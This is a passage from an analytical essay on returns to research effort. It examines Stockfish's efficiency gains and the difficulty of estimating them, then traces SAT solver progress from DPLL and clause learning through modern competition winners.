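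They chose the 80 percent split so that the first part would include the NNUE jump of 2020. Otherwise both models would be fitted only to small steps, and the comparison would depend on which happened to give a large one a higher probability. That is sensible, but it limits what the test can show. Both models were fitted to data that included the jump, and every measurement in the second part came after it. The test therefore can't show whether exponents fitted before 2020 would have predicted later progress, as a test for a stable exponent must. Jumps as large as the one in 2020 were also rather uncommon in simulated runs of the fitted model.

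The naive estimate for the same data is 2.4, the ratio of 55 percent annual growth in efficiency to 23 percent annual growth in tests. The two figures differ so much because Stockfish had not settled into its long-run growth, and the naive method counts the fast early growth as if it could last. At the fitted exponents, effort that grows by 23 percent a year eventually yields efficiency growth of only 0.825 times 23, or 19 percent a year. The influence of the starting point takes almost eight years to halve, and the record is only about ten years long. If efficiency followed a smooth path with these exponents and its growth averaged 55 percent a year over ten years, that growth would start at about 165 percent a year and end at about 30.

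### How much depends on the conversion from Elo

Suppose a doubling of computing is worth fewer than the assumed 99 Elo, so that true efficiency is A^k, with k greater than 1. Substituting this into the Jones law leaves lambda unchanged, divides beta by k and so multiplies r by k. The random part of the model doesn't alter this. Any error in the Elo value of a doubling therefore carries over in full to r.

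The figure of 99 extrapolates from speedups of a few percent. In an older experiment in *Useful data*, one copy of Stockfish had eight times the thinking time of another, which had 60 seconds per game. The copy with more time came out 218 Elo ahead, or 73 Elo per doubling. At that rate, r would be about 1.13. In 10-second games, a small speedup is worth 2.10 Elo per percent, or about 146 per doubling. Between versions 7 and 10, Stockfish gained about the same number of Elo at both speeds. If that held for the whole record, r would be about 0.56 in fast games. The matches behind the fit used the slower games, so this lower value doesn't correct the estimate, but it shows that r depends on the speed of the games as well as on the program. The range of plausible values is much wider than a standard error of 0.15 suggests.

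The Elo value of a doubling has also fallen. In the tournament above, a 20 percent difference in time was worth between 38 and 41 Elo for every release up to Stockfish 12, but 25 for Stockfish 15. Strong programs draw more of their games, and the better one gains little from a draw, so the same improvement in efficiency now adds fewer Elo. Erdil and colleagues used the same conversion between Elo and doublings throughout.

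Testers can measure efficiency gains without converting from Elo by giving the older program extra time until it matches the newer one. In 10-second games, Stockfish 14 (July 2021) needs about 6 times as much time to match Stockfish 17 (September 2024). In 60-second games, it still lost with 8 times as much time, and *Useful data* estimates that it would need 16 times as much to match Stockfish 17. With equal time, Stockfish 17 won the 60-second matches by 164 Elo with openings chosen to reduce draws and by only 72 Elo with more ordinary ones. The fixed conversion turns those leads into efficiency gains of 3.1-fold and 1.6-fold, but the real gain was more than 8-fold.

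So a fixed conversion makes progress after 2020 look much slower than it was. This apparent slowdown raises the fitted beta, because gains seem to get harder as the program improves. Correcting this error alone would therefore probably give a beta below 0.476 and an r above 0.825. The error affects only about the last three years of the data, and finding the size of the correction would require fitting the model again.

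### What the test counts leave out

Erdil and colleagues worked at the research institute Epoch AI, whose summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, describes the number of tests as high-quality data on research inputs. It treats an r just under 1 as weak evidence against self-accelerating AI progress. The test counts are precise, but it is less clear what they measure.

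Some tests take much more work than others. The May 2025 change needed more than 200,000 games over two tests, while a bad idea can fail after a small fraction of that. A month of wild guesses may therefore produce more completed tests than a month of careful refinement on the same computers. Some tests are of changes that aren't meant to make the program stronger, but they add as much to the count of effort as tests of new ideas. For example, another change from May 2025 simplified how Stockfish reuses stored search results, and its first test, of 50,528 games, only checked that the program had not become noticeably weaker.

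Fishtest also doesn't record how many people are thinking about Stockfish, or for how long. Volunteers can donate computing without contributing any ideas. If ideas are scarce and computing is plentiful, more tests will bring only slightly faster progress, which may be why lambda is as low as 0.39. In that case the estimate measures the returns to testing, and we can't use it to predict what twice as many good programmers would achieve.

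After 2020 the test counts also leave out a growing share of the computing. Developers train networks on graphics processors outside Fishtest, using data generated on the computers of Leela's volunteers. If total effort grew faster than the number of tests, r is too high. If the logarithm of total effort rose 1.5 times as fast as the logarithm of the test count, lambda and r would both be a third lower, and r would be 0.55. This correction would offset the error from the Elo conversion and might exceed it.

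Effort may also respond to progress. A promising method such as NNUE gives developers more ideas to try and volunteers more reason to run tests on their computers, which would make the fitted lambda too high. If developers test more when progress becomes difficult, the fitted lambda would be too low. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for either bias.

The most robust finding is that lambda is below 1. In Stockfish, doubling the number of tests has gone with much less than a doubling of the speed of progress. The fitted value of lambda is more than seven standard errors below 1, and it is the same under any fixed conversion from Elo. The value of r depends on both the conversion and the measure of effort, and other reasonable choices of either would change r by about a third.

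### Progress up to late 2026

Stockfish gained Elo fastest in the two years after the switch to NNUE. In the 5-second tournament, it gained about 58 points a year between January 2016 and January 2020, and 222 points in the 19 months from September 2020 to April 2022, not counting the jump from the switch itself. For later releases, the project reports each new version's gain over an older one in its own matches, always as "up to" some number of points. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, gives independent ratings for these releases, based on games with 30 minutes per game plus 5 seconds per move on a single processor thread.

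| Release | Date | Announced gain | Pohl's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 over version 15 | 3,811 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | February 2024 | up to 27 over version 16 | 3,830 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 over version 16 | 3,846 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | March 2025 | up to 20 over version 17 | 3,857 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 over version 17 | 3,875 |
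| Stockfish 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 over version 18 | 3,905 |

Pohl played 3,000 games between Stockfish 19 and each of the older versions, so each rating has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. He uses openings that give White a large advantage, because otherwise almost every game would be a draw. Even so, 63 percent of the 27,000 games in his November 2026 list were drawn. White won 9,835 games and Black won 40. At this level, the stronger program gets ahead by winning an opening with White and drawing the same opening with Black.

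In Pohl's ratings, Stockfish gained about 26 points a year from version 16 to version 17.1, and about 33 a year from version 17.1 to version 19. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign of a slowdown over these three years and no clear evidence of an acceleration. The gains announced by the project are larger because it chose its own test conditions, which are not given in the text of the announcements for versions 18 and 19.

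Progress between releases was much less even. At the end of August 2025, Jouni, a tester on a chess forum, reported in *Stockfish 5 months progress?* that the newest development version had scored 199.5 points to version 17.1's 200.5. Another member objected that 400 games could not reveal a small gain, but Jouni pointed to a match of 60,000 games that hadn't shown one either. By the middle of October, the project's own tests put the development version 28 Elo above Stockfish 17, as Jouni reported in *Stockfish 14.10.2025 is a big improvement*. In December another tester, quoted in the thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025), still feared that progress would stall again after one more gain. Version 18 came out on 31 January 2026, according to its release entry in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026), and version 19 added as much as 44 Elo more within about seven months.

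New ideas about the network contributed much to this recovery. Version 18 gives the network direct information about which pieces are under threat, and version 19 about pairs of pawns. The Stockfish team also used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish was not exhausted in the summer of 2025, since gains resumed within a few months. Five months without gains is too short a period to distinguish exhaustion from bad luck in a program that improves in steps.

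Elo gains can't show whether Stockfish returned to its rate of progress from before NNUE, because an Elo point doesn't represent the same amount of progress in both periods. Efficiency is a fairer measure. Between January 2016 and November 2018, Stockfish gained 235 Elo in 60-second games. At 73 to 99 Elo per doubling of efficiency, that is 2.4 to 3.2 doublings in just under three years. Between July 2021 and September 2024, its efficiency doubled at least 3 times, or 4 times if the estimate of a 16-fold gain is right. Efficiency therefore roughly doubled every year in both periods.

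The exponents that Erdil and colleagues fitted imply that growth in efficiency should have slowed, but the measured rate stayed about the same or rose. Stockfish 15 stood 485 Elo above Stockfish 9 in the 5-second games, which is a tenfold gain in efficiency even at 146 Elo per doubling. With a beta of 0.476, a tenfold gain cuts growth to a third of its old rate. If testing kept growing by 23 percent a year for the five and a half years between the middles of the two periods, it would have raised growth again by about two thirds, to 55 percent of the old rate.

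Part of this gap must come from the fixed conversion, which pushed beta up. The extra effort that went into networks and Leela's data probably explains some of it. But NNUE may also have made improvements possible elsewhere in the program. To reach the same nominal depth of 49 levels, Stockfish 17 examined 1/59 as many positions as Stockfish 12. Levels aren't equivalent between the two versions, so this doesn't mean the search became 59 times more efficient. It does suggest that the search became far more selective after 2020, perhaps because better evaluation lets the program safely skip more positions.

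A new fit could distinguish between these explanations if it used time handicaps instead of a fixed Elo conversion and counted the computing spent on training networks as well as the tests. The announcements of versions 18 and 19 include neither the number of tests nor the amount of training, so it is unclear whether the faster gains of late 2025 and 2026 took more effort or only better ideas. By 2023, according to the Stockfish team, Fishtest could already use tens of thousands of processor cores at once.

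## The arrival of clause learning in SAT solvers, 1994 to 2003

Switching to NNUE made Stockfish two to five times more efficient, depending on how one converts the 174 Elo gain. SAT solvers gained far more from clause learning, which turns each dead end in a search into a new constraint so that the solver does not search the same failure again. Clause learning arrived in 1996 and cut the solving time for some formulas from minutes to hundredths of a second.

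### A small formula and a hard problem

A SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true at once. Each clause joins one or more literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Here is a formula with four clauses:

(x or y), (not x or z), (not y or z), (not x or not z)

If x is true, the second clause requires z to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, so x must be false. The first clause then requires y to be true, and the third requires z to be true. This is the only one of the eight possible assignments that satisfies the formula. A fifth clause, (not y or not z), would rule it out, and a solver would then have to prove that the formula has no solution.

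Each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, so a formula with 1,000 variables has more than 10^300. SAT is also NP-complete, so a method that solved every formula quickly could be used to solve a huge family of other hard problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

But NP-completeness concerns the worst formulas of each size, and formulas that arise in practice are often much easier. In a formula that describes a circuit, the values of a few inputs determine all the other signals, and a contradiction may involve only a small part of the circuit. Exploiting this structure can make a solver thousands of times faster on such formulas, though it may still need exponential time on others.

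### Backtracking with DPLL

In the early 1990s, most solvers that could prove that a formula has no solution used DPLL, a backtracking method named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, who developed it between 1960 and 1962. The solver guesses a value for one variable and looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal must be true, which may force further values elsewhere. If every literal in a clause becomes false, the solver has reached a dead end, so it undoes its latest guess and tries the opposite value.

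Take the following five clauses, and suppose that the solver guesses variables in alphabetical order and tries "true" first.

1. (not a or c or d)
2. (not a or c or not d)
3. (not a or not c or d)
4. (not a or not c or not d)
5. (b or e)

The solver sets a, b and c to true. Clause 3 then forces d to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The solver changes c to false, but clause 1 again forces d to be true, which makes clause 2 false. Both values of c have now failed, so the solver goes back to b and makes it false. This forces e to be true but changes nothing about c and d, so the solver reaches the same two dead ends. It sets a to false only after four dead ends, and this satisfies the first four clauses.

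The failure has nothing to do with b. If the solver had guessed 20 unrelated variables between a and c instead of one, it could have reached about 2.1 million dead ends before it reconsidered a.

### How clause learning avoids the repetition

A clause-learning solver starts with the same three guesses and records them as levels 1, 2 and 3. When clause 4 fails, the solver traces the causes. The clause is false because a, c and d are all true. The first two were guesses, but d is true because of clause 3. If a and c are both true, clause 3 requires d and clause 4 forbids it, so a and c can never both be true. The solver adds this conclusion to the formula as clause 6:

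6. (not a or not c)

The new clause follows from the old ones, so it removes no solutions. It does not mention b, so the solver can jump back to level 1, where a is still true. Clause 6 now forces c to be false, clause 1 forces d to be true, and clause 2 fails. Tracing the causes again, the solver combines clauses 1 and 2 into (not a or c), and combining that with clause 6 gives (not a). The solver therefore sets a to false permanently after two dead ends, and it would still need only two if there were 20 unrelated guesses in between.

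The number of steps saved depends on the formula. Theorists have proved that, for some families of formulas, DPLL needs exponentially more steps than a method that can reuse what it has derived, so the efficiency factor, A, has no upper limit within such a family.

### GRASP, Chaff and MiniSat

In slides on modern solver design, Ganesh (2011) credits conflict analysis and jumping back over several levels to João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, whose solver GRASP appeared in 1996. *Understanding Modern SAT Solvers* (2012), a set of summer-school slides, also names RelSAT, which Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag published in 1997, as a source of clause learning.

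Each dead end adds a clause, so the solver has more clauses to check for forced values, and this checking takes most of its time. In *Chaff* (2001), Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues presented a solver of the same name that reduced this work with watched literals. In each clause, the solver watches two literals that are not false. As long as neither becomes false, the clause cannot force a value, and the solver can ignore it. If a clause has ten literals, the solver can make up to eight of them false without looking at the clause. When a watched literal becomes false, the solver looks for another to watch, and if it finds none, the remaining watched literal must be true. Backtracking requires no change to the watched literals, because undoing an assignment never makes a literal false.

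Chaff also chose its guesses differently from GRASP. GRASP tried to satisfy as many clauses as possible with each guess, which Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, describe as requiring a great deal of computation. Chaff kept a score for each literal and raised it whenever a newly learned clause contained that literal. From time to time it divided all the scores by a constant, so that older conflicts counted for less. It then guessed the unassigned literal with the highest score. This activity-based rule, known as VSIDS, takes little computation because the scores do not depend on the current assignment, and it keeps the search focused on recent conflicts.

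Chaff also used restarts, although it did not invent them. In a restart, the solver abandons all its guesses and begins the search again, but keeps its learned clauses and scores. An unlucky early guess can trap a backtracking solver for hours, and researchers at first thought that restarts helped mainly by letting the solver escape such guesses.

Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson's MiniSat followed in 2003. It updated the activity scores more efficiently and shortened learned clauses. For example, if a solver has learned (not p or not q or not r), and another clause says that q must be true whenever p is, then "not q" is redundant. The solver can keep the shorter clause (not p or not r), which takes less work to process. Biere and colleagues also credit MiniSat with clean, compact code. *Understanding Modern SAT Solvers* attributes the improved heuristics to the 2005 version, so 2003 is a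 little early for them.

### Marques-Silva's records

Marques-Silva later ran solvers from different years on nine formulas. Grace reprints his results, given here in seconds. The limit was 1,800 seconds.

| Formula | Posit (1994) | GRASP (1996) | GRASP's gain over Posit | Chaff (2003 version) | MiniSat (2003) | PicoSAT (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ssa2670-136 | 13.57 | 0.22 | 62-fold | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
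| bf1355-638 | 310.93 | 0.02 | about 15,500-fold | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| design_3 | over 1,800 | 3.93 | at least 458-fold | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| design_1 | over 1,800 | 34.55 | at least 52-fold | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | unknown | 17.47 | 110.97 | 44.95 |
| fifo8_300 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | unknown | 348.5 | 53.66 | 39.31 |
| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | unknown | over 1,800 | 99.1 | 71.89 |
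| 9pipe_9_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | unknown | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |
| c6288 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | unknown | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

Clause learning arrived with the step from Posit, a DPLL solver, to GRASP. Posit never finished the two "design" formulas, so the true gains on them may be much larger than the minimums in the table. Chaff was 11 to 99 times faster than GRASP on three of the formulas that GRASP solved, and it solved two on which GRASP timed out. Later gains were smaller and less regular. MiniSat took six times as long as Chaff on 4pipe_4_ooo, and PicoSAT was slower than MiniSat on the four easiest formulas.

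It is unclear which computers produced these times, or whether each solver ran on a machine from its own period. In an earlier collection published by Marques-Silva, bf1355-638 took 1,805.21 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 in 1996. Both times are nearly six times as long as those in the table, but their ratio, about 16,400, is almost the same. Grace suspects that the two collections used different solvers for the same years. A slower computer would also explain the difference. In that case, the same computer probably ran both solvers, so faster hardware did not contribute to the ratio. Even if hardware did contribute, two years of progress could hardly account for more than a factor of two or three.

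The choice of formulas is a more serious problem, because Marques-Silva picked the earlier ones to illustrate how fast solvers had improved, especially on industrial problems. One of them, aim200-2_0-no-1, was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1994 but took a hundredth of a second to solve in 1996. Formulas that DPLL already solved instantly, or on which learned clauses were useless, would have illustrated this poorly. These records therefore show enormous gains on some formulas, but not how common such gains were. Grace found much slower progress in later competitions, whose organisers chose the problems in advance.

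The formula c6288 remained unsolved in both collections. It is named after a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, and multipliers are notoriously difficult for this kind of solver. A test on c6288 alone would have shown no progress between 1994 and 2008.

### Knuth's solvers

Posit and GRASP had different authors, so part of GRASP's advantage may come from better programming rather than the method. Donald Knuth removed most of this difference when he wrote solvers for several generations of SAT methods in the same plain style, without hardware-specific tricks. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran these solvers on 200 formulas as a side comparison in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), with a limit of 900 seconds per formula. On a 2019 computer, Knuth's DPLL solver solved 4 formulas and his clause-learning solver solved 98. With preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before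 the search begins, they solved 45 and 104.

Some of these numbers looked odd. The DPLL solver had managed 6 formulas on a computer from 1999, two more than on the machine that was twenty years newer, and Fichte and colleagues had not checked whether the solvers' answers were correct. The revised version of *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) does include checks, and gives different results:

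| Knuth's solver | First version, 2019 computer | Revised, 2019 computer | Revised, 1999 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPLL | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| DPLL with preprocessing | 45 | 12 | 12 |
| DPLL with look-ahead | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Look-ahead with preprocessing | 15 | 23 | 16 |
| Clause learning | 98 | 98 | 30 |
| Clause learning with preprocessing | 104 | 111 | 36 |

A look-ahead solver tests the consequences of several guesses before choosing one. The largest change is the drop from 45 to 12 for DPLL with preprocessing. The 2019 computer's clock speed was 13 percent lower in the revised runs, which is far too little to explain this drop. The revised figures are better to use, and they strengthen the case for clause learning because DPLL now does poorly even with preprocessing.

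In the revised results, DPLL solved no more formulas on the 2019 computer than on the 1999 one, with or without preprocessing, while clause learning went from 30 to 98. Clause learning on the 1999 computer solved five times as many formulas as DPLL on the 2019 one. On this set, switching from DPLL to clause learning therefore helped more than two decades of hardware improvements did. We can't convert these counts into a value of A because we don't know how much longer DPLL would have needed to solve the rest.

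This comparison tests clause learning together with activity scores and restarts, which Knuth's clause-learning solver also uses, so learned clauses alone do not account for all 98 formulas. The choice of formulas also favours the newer method. They come from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and were chosen by how hard they were in practice at a time when nearly all the strong solvers learned clauses.

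The choice of formulas can also reverse the ranking of early solvers. Biere and colleagues repaired old programs, including Boehm1, a DPLL solver that won the first SAT competition in 1992, and ran them all on the same type of computer from 2016. GRASP ranks above Boehm1 on competition formulas from 2002 and 2011, but below it on those from 2019 to 2022. Boehm1 also ranks above Chaff on the 2020 and 2021 sets. The rankings don't show how many formulas separate the solvers, and modern formulas can be so large that early programs solve few of them. Still, clause learning in its first form was not a general improvement over DPLL, and its large gains came on the kinds of formulas people were trying to solve at the time.

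### How much effort came first

Nobody seems to have counted SAT researchers or their funding in the 1990s, so the surviving evidence of research effort is mostly authors' names. The groups behind the best-known solvers were small. GRASP, RelSAT and MiniSat had two authors each. Posit came from Jon Freeman's doctoral thesis, and siege, a strong solver from 2003, came from Lawrence Ryan's master's thesis. Chaff was the largest of these projects, with five authors at Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton.

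Organised work on SAT increased shortly before GRASP. The first competition took place in 1992, and from 1992 to 1993 the research centre DIMACS ran a challenge on hard problems, including SAT. The challenge produced a public set of 241 formulas and a standard file format that solvers still use. Two researchers with a new idea could now test it on shared problems and compare it with other programs, so the challenge may have contributed to the gains of 1996 even if it brought in few new researchers.

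Much of the demand for SAT solvers came from hardware verification. Chip designers wanted to prove that a circuit met its specification, or to find inputs that would reveal a fault, and they could express both tasks as SAT formulas. Marques-Silva and Sakallah presented GRASP at a conference on computer-aided design, and Chaff appeared at the Design Automation Conference. *Chaff* cites several sets of formulas by Miroslav Velev and a paper by Velev and Randal Bryant on verifying microprocessors. According to Moskewicz and colleagues, "significant effort" had gone into practical solvers for chip design and artificial intelligence by 2001, and some of these solvers were proprietary. It is unknown how much chip companies paid for this work or how many of their programmers took part.

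Even a complete list of SAT researchers would omit other contributors. The title of Bayardo and Schrag's paper on RelSAT refers to "look-back techniques" from constraint satisfaction, a neighbouring field that studies problems with more general variables and constraints. Researchers in that field had done part of the work before anyone in SAT benefited from it, just as shogi programmers prepared the way for NNUE before chess programs used it.

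Even so, a rise in effort cannot plausibly explain the gain of 1996 on the formulas in Marques-Silva's table, so clause learning counts as a burst for formulas of this kind. Suppose that solvers had previously been improving by 20 percent a year. A 62-fold gain in two years, the smaller of the two gains that the table gives exactly, is about ten times that pace. If lambda were 1, effort would have had to rise tenfold. With the lambda of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish, it would have had to rise almost 400-fold. Nothing in the record suggests that the number of people working on SAT rose by nearly that much in two years.

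Chaff is a less clear case. Moskewicz and colleagues reported that it was one to two orders of magnitude faster than solvers such as GRASP and SATO on difficult formulas, which they attributed to careful engineering of every part of the search. Over the five years since GRASP, that is a gain of between 58 and 151 percent a year, faster than chess programs but much slower than the step from Posit to GRASP. It also came from a larger team that could draw on several years of other people's experience. Malik's timeline in *The Quest for Efficient Boolean Satisfiability Solvers* shows solvers handling formulas with about 100 variables in 1986, 1,000 in 1996 and 10,000 in 2001. By those figures, the first tenfold increase took ten years and the second took five. However, Malik was one of Chaff's authors, and the number of variables is only a rough guide to how hard a formula is.

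The clearest growth in effort came after these gains. Regular competitions began in 2002 and have attracted dozens of solvers in most years. Clause learning spread slowly at first, and only 4 of the 19 solvers entered in 2002 used it, six years after GRASP. Returns to effort are hard to estimate from this period because solvers improved fastest when few people were working on them. A fit of the Jones law to the whole period would tend to give a low lambda or a high beta, even if each researcher added after 2002 had been as productive as the earlier ones.

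## SAT solvers since 2002, in competitions and on old computers

The competitions that began in 2002 are a fairer test of progress than Marques-Silva's hand-picked formulas, and the organisers publish all the times.

### Competition times from 2007 to 2011

Grace compared the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which together produced 190,074 timings. The organisers replaced most of the formulas each time, but Grace could still make 189 comparisons between consecutive competitions for formulas that came from industry or were designed by hand. For each comparison, Grace divided the formula's best time in the later competition by its best time in the earlier one. The table shows how much solving times fell per year on average.

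| Best time in the earlier competition | Comparisons | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20 | 8% | 21% | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 12% | 21% | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 16% | 43% | 24% |
| All | 189 | 13% | 36% | 19% |

A fall of 19 percent a year means the efficiency factor, A, grew by about 24 percent a year and doubled in a little over three years. It grew by about 15 percent a year in the first interval and 56 percent in the second. The second interval had a larger share of hard formulas, on which solvers improved most, but gains rose in every class of difficulty. The 2011 competition also ran on newer processors with four times the cache and sixteen times the memory, though Grace doubts that the new machines explain the whole difference. The second interval includes only 51 comparisons, so some of the increase may be due to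 chance.

Solving time fell almost to zero for some formulas, changed by less than 1 percent for about 6 percent of formulas, and rose to two to ten times its earlier level for a few.

Luck affects how quickly a solver finds an answer, and this biases the averages. A formula that some solver solved quickly by luck in one competition will tend to take longer in the next. Grace gave every formula equal weight by setting its first time to 1, so these cases make progress look slower than it was. An increase in the number of entrants can make progress look faster, because the best of 40 times is usually lower than the best of 20, even if no solver has improved.

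Developers can also tune their solvers to formulas from past competitions. Grace thought this effect was small, because solvers improved more on random formulas, which the organisers generate anew each time, than on repeated ones. But this was true only of the harder random formulas. Grace ranked the best times for each of 25 types of random formula from fastest to slowest. The time a quarter of the way up the ranking fell by 12 percent a year and the time three quarters of the way up fell by 29 percent, compared with 19 percent for repeated formulas.

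Grace's summary puts the improvement at 5 to 15 percent a year, depending on the type of problem, but the averages in the tables are 12, 19 and 29 percent. The summary's range roughly fits only the first interval, when the averages were 6, 13 and 23 percent. The tables are the better guide because Grace explains how each figure in them was calculated.

### Old solvers on a new computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider covered a longer period in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, the experiment that also included Knuth's solvers. They compared three old solvers with three new ones, using the same 200 formulas, 900-second limit and computers from 1999 and 2019. Suitable formulas were hard to find because Glucose, one of the new solvers, solved almost every formula from the DIMACS challenge of 1992–93 in less than a second, while many recent competition formulas are too large for a computer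 from 1999.

| Average number of formulas solved | First version (2020) | Revised version (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, 1999 computer | 53 | 41 |
| Old solvers, 2019 computer | 80 | 91 |
| New solvers, 1999 computer | 94 | 92 |
| New solvers, 2019 computer | 191 | 186 |

In the first version, better software let the old computer solve 41 more formulas and the new one 111 more. Fichte and colleagues also counted the formulas that at least one solver in each group solved. By this measure, the old solvers on the new computer tied with the new solvers on the old computer at 124 formulas.

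Biere and colleagues called this experiment "bogus" because some of the old solvers had given wrong answers. Chaff, for example, reported a solution to a formula that has none, within a tenth of a second and without making a single guess. Fichte and colleagues added checks in a revised version and replaced Chaff and GRASP with Jerusat and Forklift, two solvers from 2003. The new solvers now solved 51 more formulas than the old ones on the old computer and about 95 more on the new one. The old solvers on the new computer solved 134 formulas and the new solvers on the old computer solved 124, so the two groups were no longer tied. But individual solvers in the two groups still did about equally well on average.

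In both versions, the new solvers gained more from the new computer than the old solvers did. Some of this difference could arise even if better software and better hardware each divided all solving times by a fixed factor, because doubling a solver's speed lets it solve more extra formulas when many of them take slightly longer than the time limit. A rough calculation can allow for this by assuming that the logarithms of the solving times follow a bell curve. In the revised version, the old solvers on the old computer solved 21 percent of the formulas. Better hardware alone raised this to 45 percent, and better software alone to 46 percent. If the two speedups simply multiplied, together they would have raised it to about 73 percent, or 145 formulas. The new solvers on the new computer actually solved 186.

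The extra gain probably comes from solvers tuned for modern machines. A descendant of MapleSAT that won the 2019 competition solved 187 formulas on the new computer, one fewer than Glucose. On the old computer it solved 72, while Glucose solved 105. Fichte and colleagues suspect that the winner's data structures and restart rules suit processors with large caches. Christiano suspected the same kind of adaptation to bigger computers in chess programs.

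On this set of formulas, about 15 years of better software helped roughly as much as 20 years of better hardware. The new computer's clock ran 5.6 times as fast as the old one's. If clock speed were all that mattered, A would have grown by 12 percent a year, but newer processors also do more in each cycle. If the new computer was 30 times as fast at this work, A grew by about 25 percent a year, close to the rate in Grace's competition data.

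Most of the gain came between 2003 and 2008. On the 1999 computer, the best solvers from 2003 solved 43 formulas, the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 83, and a 2016 version of Glucose solved 105. That is a gain of 8 formulas a year until 2008 and fewer than 3 a year afterwards, even though almost half of the set was still unsolved. But the formulas come from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and an old computer puts recent solvers at a disadvantage, so this experiment alone isn't enough to establish whether progress slowed.

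### The main methods after MiniSat

Marques-Silva in 2019 and Sakallah in 2023 argued in talks that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in performance for almost two decades. Biere and colleagues disagreed, and used the SAT Museum, their collection of repaired solvers, to show steady improvement. Most of the newer solvers in the collection still rely on clause learning but add other methods to it.

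SatELite won the 2005 competition by simplifying each formula before passing it to MiniSat. It could, for example, eliminate a variable by replacing the clauses that contained it with their consequences. PrecoSAT, the winner in 2009, also simplified the formula repeatedly during the search, which is known as inprocessing. Its successor Lingeling added more kinds of simplification. These methods take time, so the solver needs rules for when to use each one and when to stop.

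A solver also must delete most of the clauses it learns, or they would slow down every later step. Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, introduced a better measure of a clause's quality: the number of different guess levels at which the clause's variables received their values. A clause with only a few levels is likely to force new values soon, so Glucose keeps it.

Versions of MapleSAT won the SAT competition in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The 2016 winner alternated between frequent and infrequent restarts, an idea from Chanseok Oh. Frequent restarts turned out to help prove that a formula has no solution, while infrequent ones help find a solution if there is one. Earlier researchers had expected restarts to help mainly on formulas with solutions.

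Kissat, the winner in 2020, has fewer kinds of inprocessing than its predecessor CaDiCaL but uses them more aggressively. Both programs also use local search, which starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. The main search can then use the resulting values as a guide. Successors to Kissat won in 2021 and 2022.

### Gains before and after 2010

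For the SAT Museum, Biere and colleagues ran 32 solvers on formulas from six competitions between 2002 and 2022, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The last column of the table adds up the six sets, although a few formulas may appear in more than one set.

| Solver | 2011 set (300 formulas) | 2022 set (400 formulas) | All six sets (2,000 formulas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 | 289 |
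| BerkMin (2003) | 125 | 77 | 414 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 153 | 135 | 711 |
| SatELite with MiniSat (2005) | 156 | 148 | 704 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 | 924 |
| Glucose (2011) | 212 | 191 | 989 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 203 | 205 | 1,027 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | 217 | 237 | 1,152 |
| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 276 | 1,380 |
| Kissat successor (2021) | 245 | 284 | 1,415 |
| Kissat successor (2022) | 249 | 281 | 1,433 |

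Progress slowed from 2008 to 2014. Across all six sets, the number of solved formulas rose by about 70 a year between the MiniSat versions of 2005 and 2008, but by only 17 a year from then until Lingeling in 2014. It then rose by about 59 a year until Kissat in 2020. These later gains showed that SAT solving was not running out of ideas in 2014, though the slowdown could reasonably have suggested that it was. Progress was uneven even after 2014, as the winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 formulas from the 2022 set.

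Biere and colleagues likewise describe slow improvement in most years, with jumps every three to five years. They attribute the first major jump, around 2006, to preprocessing. The table shows less benefit from preprocessing than this suggests. MiniSat with SatELite's simplifications did better than MiniSat alone on four of the sets and worse on the other two, and the totals are almost equal. The largest jump was from BerkMin to the 2005 version of MiniSat, which solved 72 percent more formulas without any preprocessing. This looks like a burst, especially since MiniSat had only two authors. But some of the older solvers cannot handle formulas as large as modern ones. On the 2022 set, the 2003 solver siege stopped before the time limit without an answer on 102 formulas.

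The number of solved formulas can't rise above the size of the set, so equal progress brings smaller gains as a set fills up. A fairer comparison divides each gain by the number of formulas that the earlier solver left unsolved:

| Formulas from | Chaff (2001) to Glucose (2011) | Glucose (2011) to Kissat's successor (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 63% | 20% |
| 2011 | 55% | 38% |
| 2019 | 42% | 30% |
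| 2020 | 31% | 50% |
| 2021 | 38% | 46% |
| 2022 | 41% | 44% |

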